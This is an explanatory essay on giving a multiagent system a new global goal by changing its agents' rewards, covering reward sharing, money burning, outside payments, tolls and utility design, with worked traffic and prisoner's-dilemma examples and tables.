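# Giving a multiagent system a new goal by changing its agents' incentives: what works and where it fails

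## What changes and what stays fixed

A multiagent system is a group of decision-makers, or agents, that act in one environment and affect each other's results. Each agent has a reward, which is a number it tries to raise, and its own way of choosing or learning actions. For example, suppose the maker of a fleet of self-driving cars built each car to shorten its own passenger's trip, and the fleet's operator now wants lower emissions across the city. The operator could order new cars or new route-planning software. Re-purposing, which looks cheaper, keeps the cars and software and changes only the rewards the cars pursue.

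Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) write the problem as g → g′ in *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*. The global goal g is a function of all the agents' behaviour that the earlier designer wanted to optimise, and g′ is the goal that replaces it. Only the rewards change, while the agents, the actions open to each of them, their learning rules and the environment stay the same.

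*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) shows how small the change can be. The researchers simulated 1,200 drivers on the streets of Csömör, a small town in Hungary, then replaced about a third of them with cars that learn their routes by a standard reinforcement-learning method. The cars kept the same algorithm and the same three routes per trip in every run. Only four weights in the reward changed: those on the car's own travel time, the average for its own group, the average for the human drivers and the average for everyone. A car with all the weight on its own time is "selfish", and one with the weight split evenly between its own time and everyone's is "social". A car whose only weight is −1 on the human drivers' time is "malicious" and learns to delay them.

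### The terms

Let x = (x_1, …, x_n) be the joint behaviour of n agents, where agent i controls x_i.

- Reward is r_i(x). Loss is the same number with its sign reversed, ℓ_i(x) = −r_i(x), which is handier for things like travel time.
- Welfare is the sum of all the agents' original rewards, r_1(x) + … + r_n(x). Maximising it means minimising the total loss, L(x) = ℓ_1(x) + … + ℓ_n(x).
- A Nash equilibrium is a joint behaviour x from which no agent gains by changing its own part alone: ℓ_i(x) ≤ ℓ_i(x with y_i in place of x_i), for every agent i and every alternative y_i.
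- The price of anarchy is the highest L(x) at any equilibrium, divided by the lowest L(x) at any joint behaviour.

The last definition follows *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022), which describes an algorithm designed to lower this ratio. When losses are positive, the ratio is at least 1. If it equals 1, even the worst equilibrium is as good for the group as perfect coordination.

A toy example with invented numbers shows how the total loss at equilibrium can exceed the lowest possible total. Ten cars travel between the same two points. The bypass always takes 20 minutes. The hill road takes 2 minutes multiplied by the number of cars on it, so a car alone takes 2 minutes and each of ten cars takes 20. If all ten take the hill road, nobody gains by switching to the bypass, so this is an equilibrium, with a total loss of 200 minutes. The lowest possible total is 150 minutes, with five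 cars on each road. The price of anarchy is 200/150, or about 1.33.

Suppose each car emits 3 kg of carbon dioxide on the hill road and 1 kg on the bypass. Total emissions are 30 kg at the equilibrium, 20 kg at the five-five split, and 10 kg if every car takes the bypass, which brings total travel time back to 200 minutes. An operator who changes the goal from g = total travel time to g′ = emissions therefore wants an outcome that the cars would not reach on their own and that does not minimize total travel time.

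The toy case has another equilibrium, with nine cars on the hill road and one on the bypass (182 minutes in total), and the operator cannot tell from the definition which of the two to expect. For this reason, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, require the designer's target to be the *unique* equilibrium of the changed game. Players who look for an equilibrium then have only one to find, whatever method they use. In what follows, a goal is reachable if some permitted change makes the target behaviour the unique equilibrium.

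### How much the designer may change

"Changing the rewards" can mean anything from a small transfer between two agents to a complete rewrite of the rewards. The permitted changes below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, and stronger changes require the designer to have more authority.

Reward sharing replaces each agent's reward with a weighted sum of all the agents' original rewards. The weights form the sharing matrix A, where A_ij is the part of agent i's loss that passes to agent j. Agent j then minimises A_1j ℓ_1(x) + … + A_nj ℓ_n(x). Under budget balance, every row of A sums to 1, so incentives only redistribute reward. Gemp and colleagues note that this rules out taxing the agents, destroying payments and creating reward from nothing. The weights in one agent's new loss can still add up to more than 1, because the constraint applies only to what each agent hands out. In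 an example from Kwon and colleagues, agent 1 ends up with 0.9 of its own loss, 0.3 of agent 2's and 0.5 of agent 3's.

Reward sharing needs no outside authority, since the owners of separate agents could agree to it themselves. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies one practical form, in which learning agents can enter formal contracts that transfer reward between them.

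Money burning relaxes budget balance by letting a row of A sum to less than 1, and the remainder is not counted in any agent's reward. An operator whose software computes the rewards can do this without anyone losing money, for example by leaving half of a passenger's delay out of the sums. Where the reward is money, somebody has to give it up. Kwon and colleagues treat the choice between the two rules as specific to each application, which seems right.

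In the toy case, equal sharing makes every car carry a tenth of the total travel time, and the five-five split becomes an equilibrium. Sharing cannot, however, make the all-bypass target the only equilibrium. A car that leaves the bypass for the empty hill road cuts its own trip from 20 minutes to 2 and delays nobody, so it will switch if it carries any of its own loss. If it carries none, it is indifferent, and all-bypass is one equilibrium among others. Burning does not help here. The problem is that emissions appear in nobody's original loss, and sharing can only recombine existing losses.

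Outside payments can depend on behaviour directly. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) analyses an interested party who cannot change the rules of a game, forbid any strategy or charge the players. The party can only promise non-negative payments for particular outcomes. It needs to see what the players did, and the players need to believe the promise. The paper's examples are a network manager who cannot alter the communication protocol, a broker who cannot alter an auctioneer's rules, and a system administrator who runs users' algorithms and may read but not edit them. Large enough payments can bring about any behaviour, so the main remaining limit is their cost. In the toy case, the operator could clear the hill road by promising each car on the bypass a reward worth slightly more than 18 minutes, but it would then owe ten such rewards every day.

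A tax creates the same incentive by taking reward away. A hill-road toll worth slightly more than 18 minutes also sends every car to the bypass, so nobody pays it. But the designer needs the right to impose the tax, which a city or a platform may have and a broker does not. The classic road toll charges each driver for the delay they cause others. In the toy case, a car that shares the hill road with four others delays each of them by 2 minutes, so its driver owes 8 minutes' worth, and this toll produces the five-five split.

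Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, added a term similar to this toll to the rewards of simulated self-driving cars, so that each car counted the delay it caused the other cars. On a small network with one of their learning algorithms, the average trip fell from 65.7 to 57.9 seconds for the self-driving cars and from 65.1 to 51.7 seconds for human drivers. However, they chose a setting in which the selfish equilibrium was already the best outcome for the system, so the new rewards helped the cars learn to reach that equilibrium but did not have to change it.

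The last option is to replace every agent's reward. This requires write access to all the rewards, which in practice only the developer or an operator who controls all the software has. It is trivial in the toy case, where the designer sets each car's loss to its own emissions. In some games, though, even this cannot produce every target. Wu and colleagues study two-player zero-sum games in which the designer can change the payoffs freely within bounds but must keep the game zero-sum. In the one-shot version, a target can become the unique equilibrium only if it has both players using the same number of actions. For example, no choice of payoffs works for a target in which one player always makes the same move while the other randomises between two.

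The more serious objection to replacing the agents' rewards is that the people they serve still have their own interests. Kwon and colleagues point out that passengers want their own trips to be short and do not care in the same way about the average trip in a city. Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, add that self-interested parties may refuse a single global reward, and that training on one scales poorly to large populations. If an operator removes the passenger's interest from the car's reward, the passenger may take a different taxi.

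### Three neighbouring problems

Designing all the rewards from scratch is an older problem, which *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) studies under the name "collective intelligence". The paper contrasts its designer, who can work with the agents' entire "psychology", with a regulator writing antitrust law, who has to add incentives to what firms already want. Re-purposing a system is like the regulator's task, since it also adds incentives to existing ones.

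In mechanism design, the branch of economics behind auctions and voting rules, a central party usually writes the rules of the interaction. The typical difficulty is that agents hold private information and may lie about it. Kwon and colleagues cite a severe limit from this field, Roberts' theorem of 1979. Roughly, a designer who cannot restrict what the agents might want can be sure of optimising only those global goals that are weighted sums of the agents' own objectives. Total emissions are not such a sum. Re-purposing avoids this limit by assuming that the designer can already read every agent's reward, which is plausible for software that the operator runs but much less plausible for cars with many owners.

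The remaining related approach is to change the environment. When London turned part of the Strand into a pedestrian space, in a project that began in 2021, the city closed a road to drivers without changing what they wanted. This approach can work very well, but it differs from changing incentives. In the game that Wu and colleagues study, the designer cannot change the rules by which actions lead from one situation to the next.

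### Why re-purpose at all

Kwon and colleagues give two reasons why even an operator who controls all the software might share rewards among agents instead of rewriting them entirely. One is that sharing leaves a smaller space to search. With n agents, there are n² weights to set, whereas the space of all possible reward functions is infinite. Even in the toy case, where ten cars with two roads have only 1,024 joint behaviours, a full rewrite requires up to 10,240 separate numbers. Sharing requires 100 weights, of which budget balance leaves 90 free. The drawback is that the best incentives may lie outside the smaller space, as they did for the all-bypass target.

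The other reason is that small changes should preserve most of the skills agents have already learned and most of the work an earlier designer put into sensible rewards. Kwon and colleagues present the reuse of skills as a hope, and whether anyone has tested it depends on what "the same agents" means.

### Two readings of "fixed agents"

On one reading, the learning rule stays fixed while the designer changes the rewards, and the agents learn again from the beginning. Ma, Wu and Zhu (2021) take this view in *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing*. Their players start without knowing the game and follow a no-regret rule, whose average loss comes to match that of the best single action in hindsight. The designer can change the losses before every round, for example through taxes or subsidies, and the players keep updating as before. The traffic and prisoner's-dilemma experiments of Gemp and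 colleagues also start from random strategies.

On the other reading, the trained policy stays fixed at the moment of the switch, and a car already trained in the city has to adapt from there. An operator with a fleet on the road faces this situation, and Kwon and colleagues have it in mind when they write about changing objectives after deployment. But they report no trial in which agents first learn under g and then switch to g′. Their results apply to agents trained from scratch and provide little evidence about how much skill survives a switch.

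The gap matters because learning on the road is slow and harms other people. Akman and colleagues trained their cars for 3,000 simulated days among human drivers whose habits were held fixed, then for 2,000 more while the humans also learned. The first phase alone would take more than eight years in a real town. The rewards stayed the same in both phases, so the cars were adapting to people, not to a new goal. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions Can Harm Urban Traffic* that the operator can't do all the training in simulation either, because no accurate models of human route choice exist. They warn that training in live traffic could destabilise it and raise carbon dioxide emissions, which would work against a new goal of lowering them.

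On either reading, a plan to re-purpose a system has to pass five checks, and a failure at one usually makes the later ones pointless:

1. Can the new goal be reached, in the sense that some permitted change makes the target behaviour the unique equilibrium?
2. If reaching it takes reward from outside the system, how much will the designer have to pay?
3. Do the agents respond to a change in their rewards in the way that the calculation assumes?
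4. Does their learning settle on the new equilibrium, or does it circle or drift away?
5. Can an algorithm find the right incentives in a system too large to solve by hand?

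## Checking whether shared rewards can reach the new goal

Kwon and colleagues work out exactly which targets are reachable in one small game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma that comes from Gemp and colleagues. In the classic dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. In this version each player picks a number between 0 and 1 instead of one of two moves. Zero is outright defection, and a higher number does more for the other player. The losses are:

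- ℓ_1 = x_1² + (x_2 − 1)²
- ℓ_2 = x_2² + (x_1 − 1)²

Player 1 controls only the x_1² term in its own loss, so it picks 0 whatever player 2 does, and player 2 picks 0 for the same reason. At this equilibrium each player loses 1, for a total of 2. If both picked 1/2, each would lose 1/2, for a total of 1, which is the lowest possible. The price of anarchy is the ratio of these totals, which is 2.

The new goal could be any function of x_1 and x_2. Since nobody can check them all, Kwon and colleagues take a point in the square of possible behaviours as the target and let g′ be the squared distance from it.

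### Solving the dilemma

Under sharing, player 1 minimises A_11 ℓ_1 + A_21 ℓ_2. Only two terms of this depend on x_1, namely A_11 x_1² + A_21 (x_1 − 1)². Setting the derivative to zero, and doing the same for player 2, gives:

- x_1* = A_21 / (A_11 + A_21)
- x_2* = A_12 / (A_12 + A_22)

Player 1's number is the fraction of its new objective that comes from player 2's loss, and player 2's number is the fraction of its own new objective that comes from player 1's loss. Neither formula contains the other player's action, so there is exactly one equilibrium as long as both denominators are positive.

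Under budget balance, A_12 = 1 − A_11 and A_21 = 1 − A_22. Player 1 goes above 1/2 when A_21 > A_11. Substituting the budget-balance equations gives 1 − A_22 > 1 − A_12, or A_12 > A_22, which is exactly the condition for player 2 to go above 1/2. The players are therefore both below 1/2, both above it, or both at 1/2. This means budget-balanced sharing covers two of the four quarters of the square, which is Proposition 3.1 in Kwon and colleagues.

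Solving the two equations for the weights gives the matrix for a particular target:

- A_11 = (1 − x_1)(1 − 2x_2) / (1 − x_1 − x_2)
- A_22 = (1 − x_2)(1 − 2x_1) / (1 − x_1 − x_2)

For the target (0.3, 0.4), player 1 keeps 0.467 of its loss and player 2 keeps 0.8. For (0.2, 0.7), the formulas give A_11 = −3.2 and A_22 = 1.8, which no permitted matrix can contain. The table lists other cases and the players' resulting original losses.

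| Target (x_1, x_2) | A_11 | A_12 | A_21 | A_22 | ℓ_1 | ℓ_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), no sharing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.467 | 0.533 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| (0, 0.4) | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 1.16 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| (1, 1), losses swapped | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.2, 0.7), with money burning | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 1.13 |

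A target that satisfies budget balance can still leave a player worse off than before sharing. For example, the target (0, 0.4) satisfies budget balance, but player 2 loses 1.16 there, more than it lost before any rewards were shared.

The centre of the square and the lines that divide the quarters are special cases. Kwon and colleagues state that each reachable target has a unique matrix, but the centre is an exception. Any budget-balanced matrix with A_11 + A_22 = 1 leads there, provided that neither entry is 0. Examples include equal sharing and a matrix in which player 1 keeps 0.2 and player 2 keeps 0.8.

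Elsewhere on the lines, the target is an equilibrium only if one player's mixed loss is zero whatever the players choose. For the target (0.2, 0.5), player 2 picks 1/2 only if A_12 = A_22. Budget balance then makes A_11 = A_21, so player 1 also picks 1/2 unless both of its weights are 0. If they are 0, player 2 carries both losses in full, and player 1 has no reason to prefer any number. Then (0.2, 0.5) is an equilibrium, but so is (0.9, 0.5). Because the equilibrium is not unique, the target is not reachable.

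A designer can still get close. The point (0.2, 0.499) is reachable with A_11 ≈ 0.0053 and A_21 ≈ 0.0013, but player 1 then has less than 1% of its original incentive. If its learning steps are proportional to the slope of its loss, it will approach the target about 150 times more slowly than it approached 0 in the original game. So agents may take too long to reach a target just inside the reachable region in practice, unless the designer is also allowed to change how fast they learn.

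### What money burning adds

Player 1's choice depends only on the ratio of the two weights in its new loss, so halving both has no effect. Under budget balance, the designer can't scale each player's weights independently, because every row must sum to 1. If rows may sum to less than 1, the designer can set each player's ratio separately. One matrix that always works is A_11 = (1 − x_1)/2, A_21 = x_1/2, A_12 = x_2/2 and A_22 = (1 − x_2)/2. Its rows never sum to more than 1, and it makes any target in the square the unique equilibrium. This confirms Proposition 3.2 in Kwon and colleagues, that money burning makes every target in this game reachable.

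For (0.2, 0.7), the recipe gives the weights in the last row of the table and discards a quarter of player 1's loss and three quarters of player 2's. A matrix that discards less has A_11 = 0.533, A_12 = 0.467, A_21 = 0.133 and A_22 = 0.2. It discards none of player 1's loss and two thirds of player 2's.

This target requires some burning. Player 1 has to weigh its own loss against player 2's at 4 to 1, and player 2 has to weigh player 1's loss against its own at 7 to 3. Both objectives put more weight on player 1's loss, so its total weight must be at least 7/3 times that of player 2's loss. Budget balance gives every loss the same total weight, so the designer has to discard more than 4/7 of player 2's loss, whichever matrix it chooses. In a fleet of cars, the software would ignore most of one passenger's delay.

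This rules out goals that are weighted sums of the players' losses, the family that Roberts' theorem leaves open to mechanism designers, unless the two weights are equal. Suppose the operator wants to minimise w_1 ℓ_1 + w_2 ℓ_2. The best point is x_1 = w_2/(w_1 + w_2) and x_2 = w_1/(w_1 + w_2), so the two coordinates always add up to 1. The line of such points runs through the two *unreachable* quarters and touches the reachable region only at the centre. An operator who wants player 1 to count four times as much as player 2 is aiming at (0.2, 0.8), which budget-balanced sharing cannot reach.

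### A test for any fixed target

Kwon and colleagues do not give a general version of this check, but one follows from their set-up in a few lines, as shown below.

Fix a target x* in which every agent's action lies strictly inside its permitted range. If x* is an equilibrium, no agent can lower its mixed loss by a small move in either direction, so the slope of that loss with respect to its own action is zero. For agent j this means

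A_1j (∂ℓ_1/∂x_j) + … + A_nj (∂ℓ_n/∂x_j) = 0,

with every slope taken at x*. Once the target is fixed, the slopes are just numbers. The weights are the only unknowns, and they enter linearly. The requirements that weights are not negative and that rows sum to 1 (or to at most 1) are linear as well. A linear program, which standard software can solve even with very many unknowns, will therefore either find a matrix or prove that none exists. For the target (0.2, 0.7), the two equations are 0.4 A_11 = 1.6 A_21 and 0.6 A_12 = 1.4 A_22, which are the 4 to 1 and 7 to 3 ratios again.

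If money burning is allowed, a matrix of zeros satisfies every condition, because agents with no incentives have no reason to leave the target. To avoid this solution, the designer can have the program maximise the smallest column total. If that maximum is zero, every matrix that satisfies the conditions leaves some agent indifferent.

For an agent that chooses a single number, there is also a quick check that needs no software. Because the weights cannot be negative, a mixture of the agents' losses can keep that number at the target only if raising it from there would reduce one agent's loss and lowering it would reduce another's, or if some agent's loss is flat there.

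For targets at the edge of the permitted range, the equations become inequalities, since an agent at 0 needs only a reason not to move up. When agents choose from a finite list of actions, the designer instead checks every switch agent j could make away from the target. For each switch, the changes in all the agents' losses, weighted by A_1j, …, A_nj, must not add up to a negative number. The conditions stay linear in both cases. For the all-bypass target in the toy example, the condition is −18 A_jj ≥ 0, so A_jj has to be 0, which is why sharing could not make that target the only equilibrium.

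Failing the test rules out a target, but passing it doesn't guarantee that the target is an equilibrium. For example, the loss 1 − (x_1 − 0.5)² has zero slope at 0.5, which is the agent's worst choice. If each mixed loss is convex in its own agent's action (it curves upward everywhere), zero slope does mark the best choice, so the target is an equilibrium.

The designer needs a stronger property to know that it is the *only* equilibrium. Let F(x) be the list of all the agents' slopes at x. A game is strongly monotone if, for some μ > 0 and any two joint behaviours x and y, the product (F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) is at least μ|x − y|². Roughly, each agent's slope has to depend more on its own action than on everyone else's. Kwon and colleagues rely on this property in their proof because a strongly monotone game has only one equilibrium, which is also the only resting point for agents who all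 follow their slopes downhill. In the dilemma, each slope depends only on the agent's own action, so the property holds for every matrix that leaves both players some weight.

Gemp and colleagues give a condition that a designer can check on the original losses, before choosing any weights. Suppose that in each loss's table of second derivatives, every diagonal entry is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, and that actions have no bounds. Then any fixed budget-balanced mixture has a unique and stable equilibrium, again assuming that every agent has some weight. They call their conditions for reaching an equilibrium "narrow", and agents with neural-network policies will rarely meet this one. For those agents, the linear test can reject a target but cannot certify it. Learning agents may also never approach a certified equilibrium, as in the zero-sum game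 that Kwon and colleagues also analyse.

Shared rewards can also fail because they have too few weights to adjust. With n agents, each agent's new loss has n weights, but only their ratios matter, so each agent has n − 1 free numbers. In the two-player dilemma, each player has one free number and one equation to satisfy, which is just enough. Seven agents have 42 free numbers in total, but if their policies have thousands of parameters, there are thousands of equations to satisfy. Almost every exact setting of the parameters is then out of reach, with or without burning.

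This is less of a problem than it sounds, because different parameters can produce the same behaviour, and an operator who wants low emissions does not care which low-emission pattern the cars settle into. But the designer then has to search over targets and weights together, and because these unknowns are multiplied by each other, the problem is no longer a linear program. Kwon and colleagues point out that even evaluating one set of incentives requires computing the equilibrium it leads to, and nobody knows a fast general method for computing Nash equilibria.

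### Agents that already share one objective

Cooperative multiagent learning usually gives every agent the same objective, and sharing rewards cannot give such a team a new goal. If every agent's loss is the same function g, then agent j's mixed loss is (A_1j + … + A_nj) · g, a constant multiple of g. Every slope condition in the linear test then becomes a condition on the slope of g, so the only interior targets that pass are points where g is already flat.

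Kwon and colleagues reach the same conclusion and add that burning does not help. It scales each agent's objective, which has the same effect as giving each agent its own learning rate and does not change the equilibria.

If an operator has already told every car to minimise the city's total travel time, for instance, there are no differing rewards to mix when the goal changes to emissions. A designer who expects goals to change therefore has a reason to keep the agents' rewards separate, even if a common objective would serve the present goal better.

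Mixing can build new goals only from what the agents already measure, as the all-bypass target showed. But these goals aren't limited to weighted sums of the losses, because each agent can get a different mixture. For example, the point (0.3, 0.4) is reachable even though the distance from it appears in neither player's loss and is not a weighted sum of the two. This works because the two losses pull each number in opposite directions at that point. Kwon and colleagues restrict their larger experiments to mixed-motive games, in which the agents' interests partly conflict and partly agree, because those games provide the variety of objectives that mixing needs. If the existing losses don't pull towards the target, the designer has to introduce a new signal, for example through outside payments.

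### What a reward rule can guarantee across many systems

So far the designer has known the whole system. But engineers often need one reward rule that works in systems whose details nobody knows in advance, such as any road network or any field of sensors. Control theorists call this problem *utility design*. Their designer writes each agent's reward from scratch, so the limits they find do not come from having to keep the old rewards. But each reward must be local, which means that it can use only information about which resources the agent uses and who else uses them.

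In this literature, agents' rewards are budget-balanced if they add up to the system's welfare at every joint behaviour. This matches the rule used above when the goal is the sum of the original rewards. Marden and Wierman (2013) prove in *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems* that no local, scalable and budget-balanced reward rule can guarantee that the best allocation is an equilibrium.

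An example much simpler than the general result shows where the difficulty comes from. Two agents choose sites to watch, and a site's value counts once, however many agents watch it. If both watch a site worth 10, budget balance makes their rewards add up to 10, so one of them, agent 1, gets at least 5. If agent 2 can watch only this site but agent 1 could switch to another worth 4, the best arrangement puts them at different sites, for a total of 14. But agent 1 would earn only 4 at the other site, so it stays with agent 2, and the total is 10. A rule that favours agent 2 fails in the same way when the agents exchange roles.

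Two reward rules would make agent 1 move in this example, but each breaks one of the conditions. Giving each agent half of the total welfare would work because agent 1's reward would rise from 5 to 7, but the agents would need to know about every site in the system. Reward sharing is also non-local when it passes rewards between agents that have no resource in common. Giving each agent its marginal contribution, the amount by which welfare would fall without it, is local and also works. An agent that doubles up at a watched site receives 0, so agent 1 leaves for the site worth 4. But while both agents are at the first site, their rewards add up to 0 instead of 10, so the rule is not budget-balanced. Marden and Wierman instead propose adding a state to the game. Kwon and colleagues list state-dependent mixtures among the extensions they have not yet tried.

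Budget balance makes it hard even to guarantee a pure-strategy equilibrium, in which no agent randomises. Gopalakrishnan (2013) describes a proof that generalised weighted Shapley values are the only budget-balanced rules that guarantee one in all welfare-sharing games. The basic Shapley value is an agent's average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the agents could arrive. The number of orders grows very quickly with the number of agents, and Marden and Wierman warn that the calculation can be prohibitive in large systems. But when a resource's value depends only on how many agents use it, the Shapley value is an equal split.

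The guarantee also depends on the setting. *Compensation Design* (2026) studies agents who have private costs of taking part and a designer with a limited budget for payments. Under these conditions, Shapley-based sharing may have no pure equilibrium.

### How close to the optimum the best rule can get

A designer who gives up on guaranteeing the optimum can still limit how bad the worst equilibrium is. *Optimal Price of Anarchy in Cost-Sharing Games* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2019) shows how to find the cost-sharing rule with the best limit. In its model, a resource with j users costs the system v·c(j), where v is the resource's own weight and c is the same function for all resources. Each agent picks a bundle of resources from its own list and bears a fraction f(j) of the cost of each resource in the bundle. The designer controls only f. The price of anarchy is the highest ratio of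 the system cost at an equilibrium to the lowest possible system cost, over all possible sets of resources, weights and lists.

Their linear program has n + 1 unknowns, and its number of constraints grows with n². It returns the best f and the exact price of anarchy under that f. They compare the best f with the equal split, f(j) = 1/j, and with marginal contribution, f(j) = 1 − c(j − 1)/c(j), for 20 agents and c(j) = j^d. The table gives the price of anarchy of the two standard rules as a multiple of the best achievable price of anarchy.

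| d | Equal split | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1.03 | 1.151 |
| 1.5 | 1.092 | 1.33 |
| 1.8 | 1.174 | 1.447 |
| 2 | 1.242 | 1.491 |

At d = 1, each additional user adds the same cost no matter how many others there are, as with emissions in the toy example. An agent charged for the cost it adds then makes the best choice for the system without knowing about the other agents, and all three rules coincide. The choice of rule starts to matter when agents raise each other's costs. On the hill road, each car's travel time is proportional to the number of cars, so total travel time rises with the square of that number and d = 2. There, marginal contribution charges drivers for their own time plus the delay they cause, as the classic road toll does, and its worst-case guarantee is 49% worse than the best rule's.

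The best rule usually leaves a little of the cost uncharged. At d = 1.2, it charges each of two users 0.484 of the cost, or 96.8% in total, and it collects about 94% from seven users. The equal split always collects 100%, while marginal contribution collects about 113% from two users and 118% from seven. These totals are calculated from the values that Chandan and colleagues report, and they are consistent with the dilemma, where a designer who could discard some loss had more options.

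When agents create value, the usual ratio is welfare at the worst equilibrium divided by the highest possible welfare, so it is at most 1 and higher is better. *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2021) gives the best guarantee for resources whose value never falls as agents join and grows by less and less. The guarantee is 1 − κ/e, where e ≈ 2.718 and the curvature κ measures how fast the gains shrink. If every agent adds as much as the one before, κ is 0 and the worst equilibrium is optimal. If κ is 0.5, the guarantee is about 82%. If the last agent adds nothing, as in the site-watching example, κ is 1 and the guarantee is about 63%.

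The best existing centralized algorithms that run in reasonable time guarantee no more than this. So, at least for this class, the shortfall seems to come from how hard the problem is rather than from leaving the decisions to the agents.

The standard rules do worse than 63% in the site-watching problem. Suppose ten agents can all watch a site worth 1, and nine of them each have a private alternative worth 0.1. Under an equal split, all ten may crowd onto the first site, where each earns 0.1 and nobody gains by leaving. The total is then 1, which is 53% of the possible 1.9.

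Marginal contribution rewards fail in a different case. Agent 1 can watch site a or site b, each worth 1, and agent 2 can watch only site a. If agent 1 is at a, agent 2 adds nothing by joining it, so agent 2's reward is 0 whether it joins or stays idle. Agent 1 gets 1 at either site, so it has no reason to move to b, and the total is 1 when it could be 2.

The second case helps explain why local rewards that do *not* reproduce the system's objective can give much better guarantees than rewards that do, as *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) shows. Under marginal contribution, when an agent moves, its reward changes by exactly as much as welfare does, so agent 1 gets no credit for a move that would help only if agent 2 moved too. A rule that gives agent 2 some reward for joining site a would lead it to move there, and agent 1 would then be better off at b. If all agents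 can deviate as one group, however, giving everyone the common objective guarantees the optimum, as *Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) notes.

*Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* (2017) cites several proofs that the Shapley value is the best budget-balanced rule, but it calls the budget-balance constraint "unwarranted" for engineered systems and gets a better guarantee by dropping it. The smoothness method, a common way to prove such guarantees, misses this advantage. It bounds the price of anarchy using a limit on how much agents can affect each other, and *Distributed control and game design* (2019) shows that a rule whose rewards add up to less than welfare never gets a better bound this way than a balanced rule does. Exact calculations for site-watching problems show that such a rule can be better. This is a good argument for letting rewards fall somewhat short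 of welfare when the agents are software, but a much weaker one when the rewards are somebody's money.

The right rule also depends on what the agents can observe. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025) extends the linear-programming approach to agents that observe only some of the others, and finds that marginal contribution is the optimal rule when agents cannot observe each other's choices. In its numerical tests, the rule designed for full information stayed close to optimal even when some or all agents could no longer observe the others. This is somewhat reassuring for operators with unreliable communications, although it is not a theorem.

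All these guarantees concern the worst equilibrium, but a designer who gives a running system a new goal may care more about a particular one. Under marginal contribution, the optimum is always an equilibrium, though there may be others. Chandan and colleagues cite work suggesting that rules tuned to improve the worst equilibrium make the better ones less efficient. So the ordinary toll may be the better choice, despite its poor worst case, if the operator can start the agents close to the desired behaviour. The worst case matters more when the agents will learn from random starting points.

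## Working out what outside payments would cost

When no mixture of the agents' existing rewards leads to the new goal, the designer can add reward from outside. Monderer and Tennenholtz work out the minimum outside reward needed when the designer can only promise payments.

They assume only that players avoid dominated strategies. One strategy dominates another if it earns at least as much whatever the other players do, and more in at least one case. Players therefore do not need to predict each other or agree on an equilibrium. The designer looks for promised payments that make each player's part in the target outcome dominate all of that player's other strategies. The k in "k-implementation" is the most the designer actually pays once the players behave as intended. Promises attached to other outcomes can be large without adding to k.

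### The price of a single outcome

In one example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast one gets a payoff of 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same provider, its speed halves, so each gets 3 on the fast one or 2 on the slow one.

Suppose the designer wants agent 1 on the fast provider and agent 2 on the slow one. It promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both use the fast provider, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both use the slow one. Agent 1 now does better on the fast provider whatever agent 2 does, getting 13 instead of 4 if agent 2 uses the fast provider and 6 instead of 2 if agent 2 uses the slow one. Agent 2 does better on the slow provider, getting 12 instead of 6 if agent 1 uses the slow provider and 4 instead of 3 if agent 1 uses the fast one. The agents therefore choose different providers, as the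 designer wanted, and the designer pays nothing because both payments require them to share one.

For any target z in a finite game where each agent has at least two strategies, the price is

k(z) = Σ_i max over x_i of [U_i(x_i, z_−i) − U_i(z_i, z_−i)],

where U_i is agent i's original payoff and z_−i is what the target asks of everyone else. In words, the designer adds up the most that each agent could gain by deviating alone.

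The proof first finds the least the designer must pay. Paying an agent for anything other than its part z_i only makes z_i harder to establish, so a cheapest plan pays only for z_i. When the others play their parts, z_i has to earn at least as much as the agent's best alternative, so the payment at the target must cover the agent's largest gain from deviating. Paying exactly that amount at the target is enough if, for every other behaviour of the other agents, the designer promises enough to keep z_i best, with a little extra somewhere to make the dominance strict. The designer never has to make those promised payments, because the other agents play their parts.

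Each term is zero when the agent has nothing to gain by deviating, so the outcomes that cost nothing are exactly the equilibria. The other two outcomes in the example are not equilibria. If both agents use the fast provider, each could get 4 instead of 3 by switching to the slow one, so the price is 1 + 1 = 2. If both use the slow provider, each could get 6 instead of 2 by switching, so the price is 4 + 4 = 8.

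The formula is easy to apply to the ten cars, where each car on the bypass has an incentive to switch to the hill road. Prices in the table are in minutes' worth of reward per day.

| Cars on the hill road | Emissions (kg) | Total travel time | Payment to each bypass car | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 200 | none on the bypass | 0 |
| 9 | 28 | 182 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 26 | 168 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 24 | 158 | 4 | 12 |
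| 5 | 20 | 150 | 8 | 40 |
| 3 | 16 | 158 | 12 | 84 |
| 0 | 10 | 200 | 18 | 180 |

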